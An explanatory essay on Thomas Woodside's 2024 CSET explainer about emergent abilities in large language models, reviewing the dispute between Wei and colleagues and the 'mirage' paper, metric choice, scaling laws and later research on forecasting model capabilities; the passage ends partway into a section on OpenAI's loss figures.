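# Thomas Woodside's 2024 explainer on emergent abilities in large language models

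## What the explainer is and the ideas it rests on

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: An Explainer* is a short guide for policymakers by Thomas Woodside. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it on 16 April 2024. It covers a dispute about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The dispute is over whether new abilities appear suddenly and without warning as developers make the models larger, or only seem to because of how researchers score the models.

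The dispute is mainly between two papers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* ("the 2022 paper"), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, and argued that nobody could have predicted them from the small models. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* ("the mirage paper"), in which they attributed the jumps in ability to the choice of metric. Woodside thinks both have a point. Better metrics can make some apparent jumps predictable, but researchers devised those metrics after seeing the jumps, and forecasts of what the next model can do remain unreliable. Woodside writes that unexpected abilities are "neither magical nor inexplicable", but a dangerous one that appeared suddenly could still leave too little time to respond,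 so Woodside ends by calling for more research on prediction and measurement.

Woodside was then a Horizon Junior Fellow on CSET's Foundational Research Grants team. According to his CSET biography, he had studied computer science at Yale, worked as a machine learning engineer at startups and at NASA, and done research on machine learning safety and security at UC Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety. Two months before the explainer, he published a piece urging Congress to write reporting requirements for advanced AI into law.

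### Two meanings of "emergence"

Woodside first explains the word "emergence", which causes much of the confusion about emergent abilities. In the study of complex systems, a system shows emergence when an observer cannot easily work out what the whole will do by inspecting its parts. Ant colonies and market prices are examples. A car is different because its designers chose each part for a purpose, many people know how the parts fit together, and a mechanic can replace a broken part with an identical one, which is much harder to do in a bureaucracy. Most software is like a car in this respect. Programmers split a problem into modules and usually call unplanned behaviour a bug.

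Neural networks, the kind of program used to build language models, are another example of emergence, like the ant colony. Rather than writing in facts such as "apples grow on trees", developers specify a fairly simple structure and a training procedure, start from random numbers, and let the procedure adjust them. The result is billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually, and people find out what the model can do by trying it. Woodside points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this older sense, which makes the word nearly useless for telling one ability from another.

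Bedau distinguishes two kinds of emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. In "strong" emergence, the whole has causal powers that no account of the parts could explain. In "weak" emergence, the behaviour of the whole does follow from the parts, but their interactions are so complex that one may have to simulate the system step by step to learn the outcome. Woodside sets strong emergence aside in a footnote and describes something close to the weak kind.

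Around 2021, machine learning researchers began to use "emergence" in a newer, narrower sense, for abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably with scale, meaning the size of a model and of its training. They took the idea from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued against the view that only the study of elementary particles is truly fundamental science. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and rebuild the world, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". One of his examples was superconductivity, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had every fundamental law they needed. The essay makes its argument without using the word "emergence".

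Fifty years later, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to AI. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) used "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for the abrupt ones. For example, a nuclear reaction starts abruptly when enough uranium is packed together. Steinhardt also counted gradual changes as emergence, such as people specialising in trades as a population grows.

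The 2022 paper cites both Anderson and Steinhardt but drops the distinction. It formally defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Woodside notes that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues clearly intend both, since they go on to describe performance that stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it. The omission matters because gradual improvement would also satisfy the definition. In a footnote, he points out that professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, but they developed those abilities gradually.

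A survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found that the 2022 definition is the one most used in the academic literature. Complexity scientists dislike it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence requires a new and much shorter description of the system to become possible, in the way that fluid dynamics describes water without following the molecules. It doesn't require a jump or a surprised observer. Their definition is also stricter than the older sense of emergence as Woodside describes it. On their test, someone has to show that the network has formed compact internal representations that produce the ability, and it isn't enough that nobody can infer the ability from the numbers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the 2022 definition misleads readers into thinking that only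 unpredictable abilities are emergent.

These objections to the vocabulary are fair, but whether abilities appear abruptly and whether anyone can predict them are factual questions that don't depend on the name. Woodside keeps the newer usage because it has stuck. In this dispute, then, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that appears suddenly and is hard to predict from the smaller models.

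### How a language model learns, and how researchers score it

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. In an example from Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026), the text is "The cat sat on the" and the model assigns 0.41 to "mat", 0.19 to "floor" and 0.11 to "sofa". The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

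Models are trained on existing text, so their guesses can be checked against what actually comes next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* describes a cycle of guessing, checking and updating. Given "Mary had a little", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm called backpropagation then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that "lamb" will get a higher probability next time. Loss measures how bad the guesses were, and it is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that followed. Researchers usually report it as an average over a large body of text that the model was not trained on.

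Learning to guess words can give a model other abilities because a task can be written as unfinished text. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani give the example "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", which a model completes correctly by translating the term.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss, which measures the error in a model's guesses, fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Their rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Training the largest version of OpenAI's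 GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The loss curve is a power law, which means that each doubling of scale multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and their fitted exponent implies that ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers it by about 11%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind, though "law" is a strong word for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats such formulas as local empirical models because different experimental ranges can have different slopes. The smooth decline has held up well, but Woodside warns that later work has superseded the particular trend in his graph.

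Few people outside a laboratory care about loss, though. To learn whether a model can translate or add, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an agreed scoring method. They call these tests downstream tasks because the model was trained to do something else, which is to predict text. One large benchmark, BIG-bench, has 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that scores on most of those tasks rose smoothly as models grew, while scores on others stayed near zero for a while and then jumped.

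A score also depends on what one counts. Suppose someone memorizing a ten-digit phone number gets five digits right on Monday, seven on Wednesday, nine on Friday and all ten on Sunday. The number of correct digits rises steadily, but no call reaches the right person until Sunday. Counting successful calls is an all-or-nothing metric, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer. For language models, the common ones are exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Counting digits is a partial-credit metric, which also measures how close a wrong answer came. Researchers can, for instance, count the wrong tokens in an answer or look up the probability that the model gave to the right option.

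### How loss can fall smoothly while a score jumps

The standard example of a jump is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Loss on general text fell smoothly over the same range of model sizes.

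Both can be true because loss is an average over all the test text, which might include recipes, court judgments, football reports and a few sums. Ganguli and colleagues call any one task "a tiny slice" of what the model does. A model could go from failing at addition to doing it well while barely changing the average. They compare this with the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for a season.

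The weather comparison is useful for showing that a smooth overall trend can contain abrupt changes in its parts, but it doesn't explain why addition improved suddenly rather than gradually. The paper acknowledges this: "It is not clear when or why this happens." Weather also varies in both directions, whereas performance on addition rose and stayed high. Children learning to swim may be a closer comparison. If each child goes from sinking to swimming in one afternoon, but on different afternoons, the number of swimmers still rises steadily over the term.

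The metric is another possible cause. As in the phone number example, a model scored by exact match on three-digit sums can slowly become more reliable on each digit but still score close to zero until it gets all the digits right at once. The mirage paper argues for this explanation, which Wei and colleagues had already raised as a possibility.

How sudden the jump looks also depends partly on which model sizes were tested and how the graph is drawn. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the jump from 8% to 80% spans an unmeasured thirteenfold increase in size. Researchers also usually draw these graphs with a logarithmic scale axis, as *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes, so each step along it multiplies the compute. On an ordinary axis, the stretch from 13 to 175 billion parameters would fill more than nine tenths of the graph, and the rise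 would look like a slope. The logarithmic axis is still a sensible choice, since loss itself improves with multiples of scale.

### Why the question reached policymakers

This matters to legislators because, as Woodside writes, developers program no ability explicitly and test for abilities only after training. A company can therefore forecast a planned model's loss rather well, and commit large sums based on that forecast, without knowing whether the model will be able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. Woodside gives finding and exploiting such vulnerabilities as an example of an ability that would be harder to handle if it appeared all at once.

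Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had focused on this combination in their 2022 paper, which they wrote partly for policymakers. They argue that scaling laws make it less risky to invest in a bigger model, so companies build it, but the consequences are hard to foresee because its specific abilities are unpredictable. They add that a language model accepts any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it, whether or not it appeared in a sudden jump. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything.

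The press described emergence more dramatically. In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited Google, and its correspondent Scott Pelley called emergent properties the "most mysterious" of the AI issues discussed. CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* stated that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have" and gave the example of a Google program that had "adapted, on its own" to Bengali. AIwire (2023) reported that the linguist Emily Bender accused CBS and Google of "peddling AI hype". Woodside corrects the press version by noting that no scientific definition of emergence ever included the claim that models teach themselves.

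The line about models "teaching themselves" seems to mix two senses of emergence. One is that nobody programs a model's skills one by one, which is true of every neural network and isn't especially mysterious. The other is that some skills surprise the people who built the model, which is a newer and more contested claim. "Teaching themselves" makes both sound like the work of a machine with its own plans. Yet Google's James Manyika explained the mechanism well in the same broadcast. He said "peanut butter and?", Pelley answered "Jelly", and Manyika explained that the chatbot was doing the same thing, predicting the next word.

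By the time the explainer appeared, opinion had begun to turn against the idea of emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine wrote in February 2024 that "so-called emergent abilities" develop gradually and predictably, depending on how one measures them. The House Science Committee had gone further by describing the 2022 paper as debunked.

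## The two papers and Woodside's judgement between them

The paper that the committee called debunked consists largely of graphs. In the main set, Wei and colleagues plotted scores on eight tasks against training compute, using results from five families of models. Each curve stays flat near chance and then rises.

One of the tasks is arithmetic, where GPT-3 shows the same jump again. On a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, its scores rose above zero at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose above zero at 68 billion parameters, or about 10²³ FLOP. Performance at unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling improved sharply at around the same model sizes.

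Wei and colleagues allow that an ability can emerge at different scales in different models. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model family, beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion had not, possibly because PaLM's training data were better. The threshold is even harder to predict if it depends on training as well as size.

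The paper's strongest example is Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla. GPT-3's developers suspected the problem was that the model reads text in one direction only, and suggested trying a two-directional model of similar size. But PaLM was also one-directional, and its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, scored clearly above chance. It is usually hard to check a claim that nobody could have predicted an ability, because nobody tried to predict it, but in this case experts had examined the flat results and wrongly suspected the one-directional design.

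Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own argument. They wrote that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought this was "at best an incomplete explanation", because many of the jumps came on classification tasks, where the model picks from a few options rather than writing a long answer. Strict marking of the final answer also can't explain why the intermediate steps in multi-step problems went suddenly from random to good.

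They then measured LaMDA's loss on six of the tasks. Among the small models, loss fell with size even while scores stayed flat, so the models were getting better at something. On the three multiple-choice tasks, though, they may not have been improving at the task itself. The probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first, as larger models made less extreme guesses, and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose.

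### The mirage paper's formula

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a simple mathematical model. They start from a scaling law for the loss per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters:

$$\text{loss} = (N/c)^{\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability $p$ that the model gets a token right is then $e^{-\text{loss}}$, which rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then:

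$$\text{chance that the whole answer is right} \approx p^{L}$$

$$\text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

Exact match follows the first formula. The second approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. For a five-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected wrong tokens |
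|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Accuracy rises about tenfold between the second row and the third, but the number of wrong tokens falls only from 2.5 to 1, so the model itself has not changed abruptly.

The accuracy column also forms a smooth curve when measured finely enough. It looks like a jump partly because small tests can't measure very low scores. At $p = 0.3$ the model gets about one answer in 400 fully right, so it has about a 78% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, which makes it look unable to do the task at all. On 10,000 questions it would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues add a third cause: researchers have tested too few large models to fill in the steep part of the curve.

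They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. In an extreme case, a model that gets half its sums perfect and the other half completely wrong has a $p$ of 0.5, but its accuracy is 50%, not the 3% the formula predicts. So the formula is a guide to the general shape of the curve, but it isn't reliable for exact values.

The more important assumption is that $p$ itself rises smoothly on the task in question. A smooth average loss doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to measure $p$ for each task.

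### Three tests of the idea

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. Performance jumped on answers of four or five digits under exact match, but improved steadily under token edit distance. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some answers right, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as $p^L$ implies.

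This is good evidence that scoring can create the appearance of a jump, but the curves are based on only four models, because those were the ones OpenAI offered to outside users. The two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and performance could change a lot within that 26-fold gap without showing on the graph.

Their second test used published BIG-bench results, since most of the other models were private. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics appeared, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The figure is striking, but interpreting it requires knowing how many BIG-bench tasks are scored with those two metrics. If most are, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

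They also took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared. This at least partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about classification tasks, because each choice is marked either right or wrong even when the answer is one letter long. But a benchmark averages over many questions. If questions changed from wrong to right at different scales, the average would rise gradually, so a jump requires many of them to change at about the same scale, which the formula doesn't explain.

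A lower Brier score also doesn't always mean that a model has improved at the task, as Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that spreads its confidence evenly gets 0.75. The second model's error is half as large, though it is no better at identifying the answer. The larger LaMDA models made less extreme guesses on the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, so this may explain some of LaMDA's smooth improvement.

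In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create sudden abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classified handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network got every character in a set right. These experiments prove that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but they can't establish that harsh metrics produced the jumps in language models.

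### How much the mirage paper claimed

The authors themselves write that nobody should read the paper as denying that language models can have emergent abilities, and that their message is only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". They also comment on a rival theory, in which some jumps are real breaks in the scaling law, that "both explanations could be true".

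The preprint by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) carried a similar disclaimer, but it also described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The final version weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The publicity was closer to the preprint. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He also said of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming", but neither the formula nor the experiments support a forecast that broad.

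The paper still became prominent. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) named it one of two outstanding papers in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepted 3,540 papers that year.

### Wei's reply

Wei replied in a 2023 personal blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people want exact answers for many tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any scheme for awarding it would be arbitrary.

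Miranda disagrees. In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), he points out that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, because nobody concludes from one mistake that the pupil can't do maths. Both have a point, but Wei wants a score to show whether the model is useful yet, while Miranda wants it to show how far the model has come. Miranda's question is more helpful for predicting the next model, and Wei largely concedes this when he writes that a smooth substitute metric would be "very significant" if it made the strict score predictable.

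Woodside had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth curve could be used to predict when an ability would appear. He suggested that researchers could demonstrate this convincingly by measuring loss and accuracy on a set of small models, using them to predict a large model's loss, and then converting that loss into an exact-match score. Until somebody did this and reported how accurate the prediction was, a smooth curve implied only that the ability would probably appear eventually.

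Wei also argues that some tasks jump even without a strict metric. The 2022 paper rescored three tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's text with a reference answer and can give partial credit, and performance still rose sharply at the same scale. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves strict. For example, BLEU scores matching runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. That is a good rebuttal for those two metrics, but the appendix doesn't address BLEURT.

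His other example is harder to answer because the loss itself had a large kink when LaMDA converted phonetic symbols into spelling. The mirage paper's model assumes that loss is smooth, so changing the metric can't remove the problem. The example covers only one task and one family of models, but later work has found more cases like it.

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models and tested them on two sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. They measured the probability that a model gave to the right option, which is a partial-credit metric. This probability stayed at the level of guessing until the model's general loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually rather than jumping. Even so, someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve would have had no warning of the improvement.

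*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) complicates both sides' arguments. The researchers trained small models hundreds of times on the same addition task, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs split into those that could do the task and those that couldn't, even when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. If large models behave the same way, a published jump may be real for that model but partly due to luck, because developers usually train only one model at each size.

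### Where Woodside comes down

Woodside didn't have these last results, but his judgement in the CSET explainer fits them fairly well. He notes that the smooth metrics came after the jumps and that prediction in advance is unresolved. He also argues that the all-or-nothing metrics often matter more in practice and that the 2022 authors had foreseen the objection.

Woodside's point about practical importance is right for many tasks. A model that almost finds a working software exploit is much less dangerous than one that finds it. The point applies less to a translation or a draft letter, which a person can correct. Boaz Barak's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, written a few months before the explainer, makes a helpful comparison with an athlete who jumps a little higher each week of training, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that long chains of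 reasoning resemble the hurdle, because one wrong step can ruin the answer. He also thinks people often won't know how to break a task into measurable steps until somebody has solved it, which supports Woodside's doubts about relying on smooth metrics.

Woodside quotes the 2022 paper's warning that strict metrics may disguise gradual improvement, but leaves out its argument that this doesn't fully explain emergence. A reader could easily conclude that Wei and colleagues had already accepted the case that the mirage paper later made.

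He also writes, wrongly, that the mirage paper "devised smooth metrics". The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already in BIG-bench, and token edit distance is a small adaptation of a standard way to compare strings of text. Schaeffer and colleagues make a point of using well-known metrics, and the only one they say they designed themselves is the harsh one for rebuilding images. Smooth metrics were therefore available before anyone noticed the jumps, which weakens Woodside's argument about timing. It doesn't defeat the argument, because nobody had used those metrics to give a warning.

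Woodside also gets his main example wrong. He says the mirage paper shows smooth progress on three-digit addition, but its arithmetic tests were two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Quanta Magazine had made the same mistake two months earlier, reporting that the Stanford team "tested the same task". The error matters little, since four-digit addition raises the same question.

A more serious problem is his statement that the researchers could use the smooth metric to "directly predict" the sudden changes in the strict one. They predicted how a change of metric, a longer answer or a bigger test would affect the scores of existing models. They didn't use small models to forecast the score of a larger, untested one. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar criticism in Quanta, noting that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics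 will show a jump, or when. Woodside is more accurate a few paragraphs later, when he remarks that prediction is unresolved, and the researchers themselves went on to study that problem.

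## Whether capabilities can be predicted before a model is trained

The mirage paper shows that some scores rise smoothly under the right metric. Woodside wanted a way to forecast a large model's score from small models, which is harder. A smooth curve helps but doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because many curves fit the same few early points. Policymakers need more than score forecasts, since someone has to think of an ability and write a test for it before there is a score to forecast. Since 2024, researchers have had some success and many failures at forecasting particular scores, but they have made little progress on knowing which abilities to test for.

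### Why the wrong options matter

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why loss is so much easier to predict than test scores. The three researchers who wrote the mirage paper worked on it with a larger team. They tested five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the models' scores on each question followed their training compute.

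To score a multiple-choice question, researchers first take the probability the model gives to the text of each option, out of everything that could come next. They then divide each probability by the total for all the options, so that the shares add up to 1. If the metric is accuracy, the model's answer counts as correct when the right option has the largest share.

The relationship with compute weakens between the right option's probability and the final accuracy score. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the logarithm of the right option's probability. (A correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always went with a better score, and 0 would mean no relationship.) That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared the right option with the others. Switching to the Brier score made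 almost no difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

A made-up question with four options shows how this can happen.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
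| Right option's share of the total | 45% | 32% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The larger model assigns the right option ten times the probability that the smaller one did, so its loss on that answer has improved. But its probability for one of the wrong options has also risen, and it now gets the question wrong. In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

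The Brier score can't fix this because it uses the same shares, which weakens one of the mirage paper's arguments. Rescoring LaMDA with the Brier score made the jumps disappear, but a curve without jumps can still be hard to extend. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether such trends would hold for larger models.

Their study measures correlation rather than forecast accuracy. A high correlation means that models with more compute did better, but it doesn't mean that anyone could predict how much better the next one would do. It might still be possible to forecast the score on a whole benchmark reasonably well when correlations on single questions are low, although they argue that the effects of wrong options don't simply cancel out in the average.

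Meta came close to running Woodside's proposed test when it developed its Llama 3 models in 2024. It used small models to forecast the largest model's loss on the right answers to ARC Challenge, converted that loss into accuracy, and reported a forecast only slightly below the actual score. However, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to work out the conversion, and those models could already answer many of the questions, so nobody could use the same method to predict an ability that no existing model had.

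### How often a trend holds

One success on one benchmark could be a lucky choice of benchmark. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results, and checked how many followed the expected curve:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here $y$ is the score on the task, $x$ measures how badly the model predicts a fixed body of text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The law is called linear because plotting $y$ against $e^{cx}$ gives a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models.

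Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. Only the last pattern looks like an emergent ability. Most of the tasks were therefore hard to predict, but this doesn't mean that 61% of abilities arrive suddenly.

Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers ran the experiments. Scores on Commonsense QA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, went up and down in the first study but followed a clear trend in a second one, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, where the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering task, measuring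 loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets seemed to produce better models.

Lourie and colleagues conclude that forecasters have to check that a scaling law holds for their own models and task before they use it. This advice is sensible but hardest to follow for emergent abilities, because there is no trend to check if every small model scores zero.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, is more hopeful about small models. It found that models with as few as 4 million parameters follow a scaling law for loss if researchers tune training settings, such as the learning rate, thoroughly enough. The team estimated the law accurately with 256 combinations of settings at each model size, but couldn't see or reliably estimate it with 4 or 16. Past failures may therefore be partly due to poor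 tuning, though small errors still build up as researchers extend the curve.

The same paper relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their training data are the same. It adds that this holds "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". A developer could therefore know that a planned model will match another model with the same loss without knowing what either can do.

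### The part played by chance

Zhao and colleagues' addition runs succeeded or failed depending only on their random starting point, and the team found a similar split in ordinary language models. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the final layers with random numbers, and retrained each model 80 times. The training text was mostly news, with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

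When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the smaller model's runs formed two groups. One scored near zero, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher. Much of the difference arose because the successful runs had learned to answer in the required format, which is a modest ability. But the split also appeared in the models' loss on the questions, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created it. The runs' loss on their training text didn't split.

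Success on the addition task became possible abruptly, for example when the researchers went from two layers to three, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. This partly supports both sides of the dispute. There was a real threshold, as Wei and colleagues would expect, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, and a graph with one run per size could easily put the jump in the wrong place. A forecast for such an ability should therefore be a probability, but estimating it takes many runs at each size, which nobody can afford with the largest models.

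In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify what changes inside a model when some of these abilities appear. They examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one, in saved copies of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence. Every run at the two largest sizes learned to do it, but some smaller models never did. When a model learned the task, the ability appeared abruptly, at a point that varied between runs and came earlier on average in larger models.

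The researchers then transferred attention patterns from the copy saved just after the jump to the copy saved just before it. Transferring the patterns of 16 attention heads, which each compute one pattern, recovered most of the improvement. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the ability appeared. However, they chose the 16 heads with the largest effect, and the tasks were simple, such as completing a pattern or working out which person in a sentence receives something.

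If researchers know which internal pattern an ability needs, they can watch for it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this in 30 two-layer models learning to copy repeated sequences. An attention head that looks at the preceding token forms before the models can copy. An alarm based on that head gave a median of 975 training steps' warning, about 15% of the run, while an alarm based on loss gave 50. With its settings fixed in advance, the method correctly predicted the timing in 19 of 20 new runs. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the preceding token was useful even without copying, the alarm went off in all ten runs where copying could never develop. A combined alarm that also checked the model's behaviour avoided these false alarms.

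Howe's warning comes during training, and only for an ability whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. It could help a developer decide when to pause and run tests, but not whether to start training.

None of these three studies repeated its training runs on a model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Larger models learned the simple tasks more reliably, so chance may matter little for tasks that are easy for today's models. It is unknown whether it matters for tasks that a frontier model can barely do. The studies are good evidence that smoothly falling loss doesn't make every ability predictable, but they can't show how often the largest models will surprise their developers.

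### Forecasts by people

People can also forecast AI progress by combining what they know about spending, research and past trends, without fitting a curve to small models. Woodside cites two rounds of forecasting competitions that Steinhardt organised. In 2021, forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2022 that were far too low. The 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much better, which gave some reason to think that people were learning.

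More recent results are less encouraging. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most were too low. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts were closer but still too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. They had reached 94% by September.

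The questions and forecasters differed from Steinhardt's, so the results don't prove that anyone got worse at forecasting. They also don't show that mathematical ability emerged suddenly in the sense disputed here. A forecast for a date can fail because companies spend more than expected or find better training methods, even if performance rises quite smoothly with scale.

FrontierMath was also an easy case in one respect, because the test already existed and everyone knew it was worth watching. People who forecast too low year after year can correct by guessing higher, but only for abilities that someone has thought to measure.

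### What OpenAI's loss figures bear on

Loss, unlike capabilities, is supposed to be predictable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. His figures are for log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains is another name for loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

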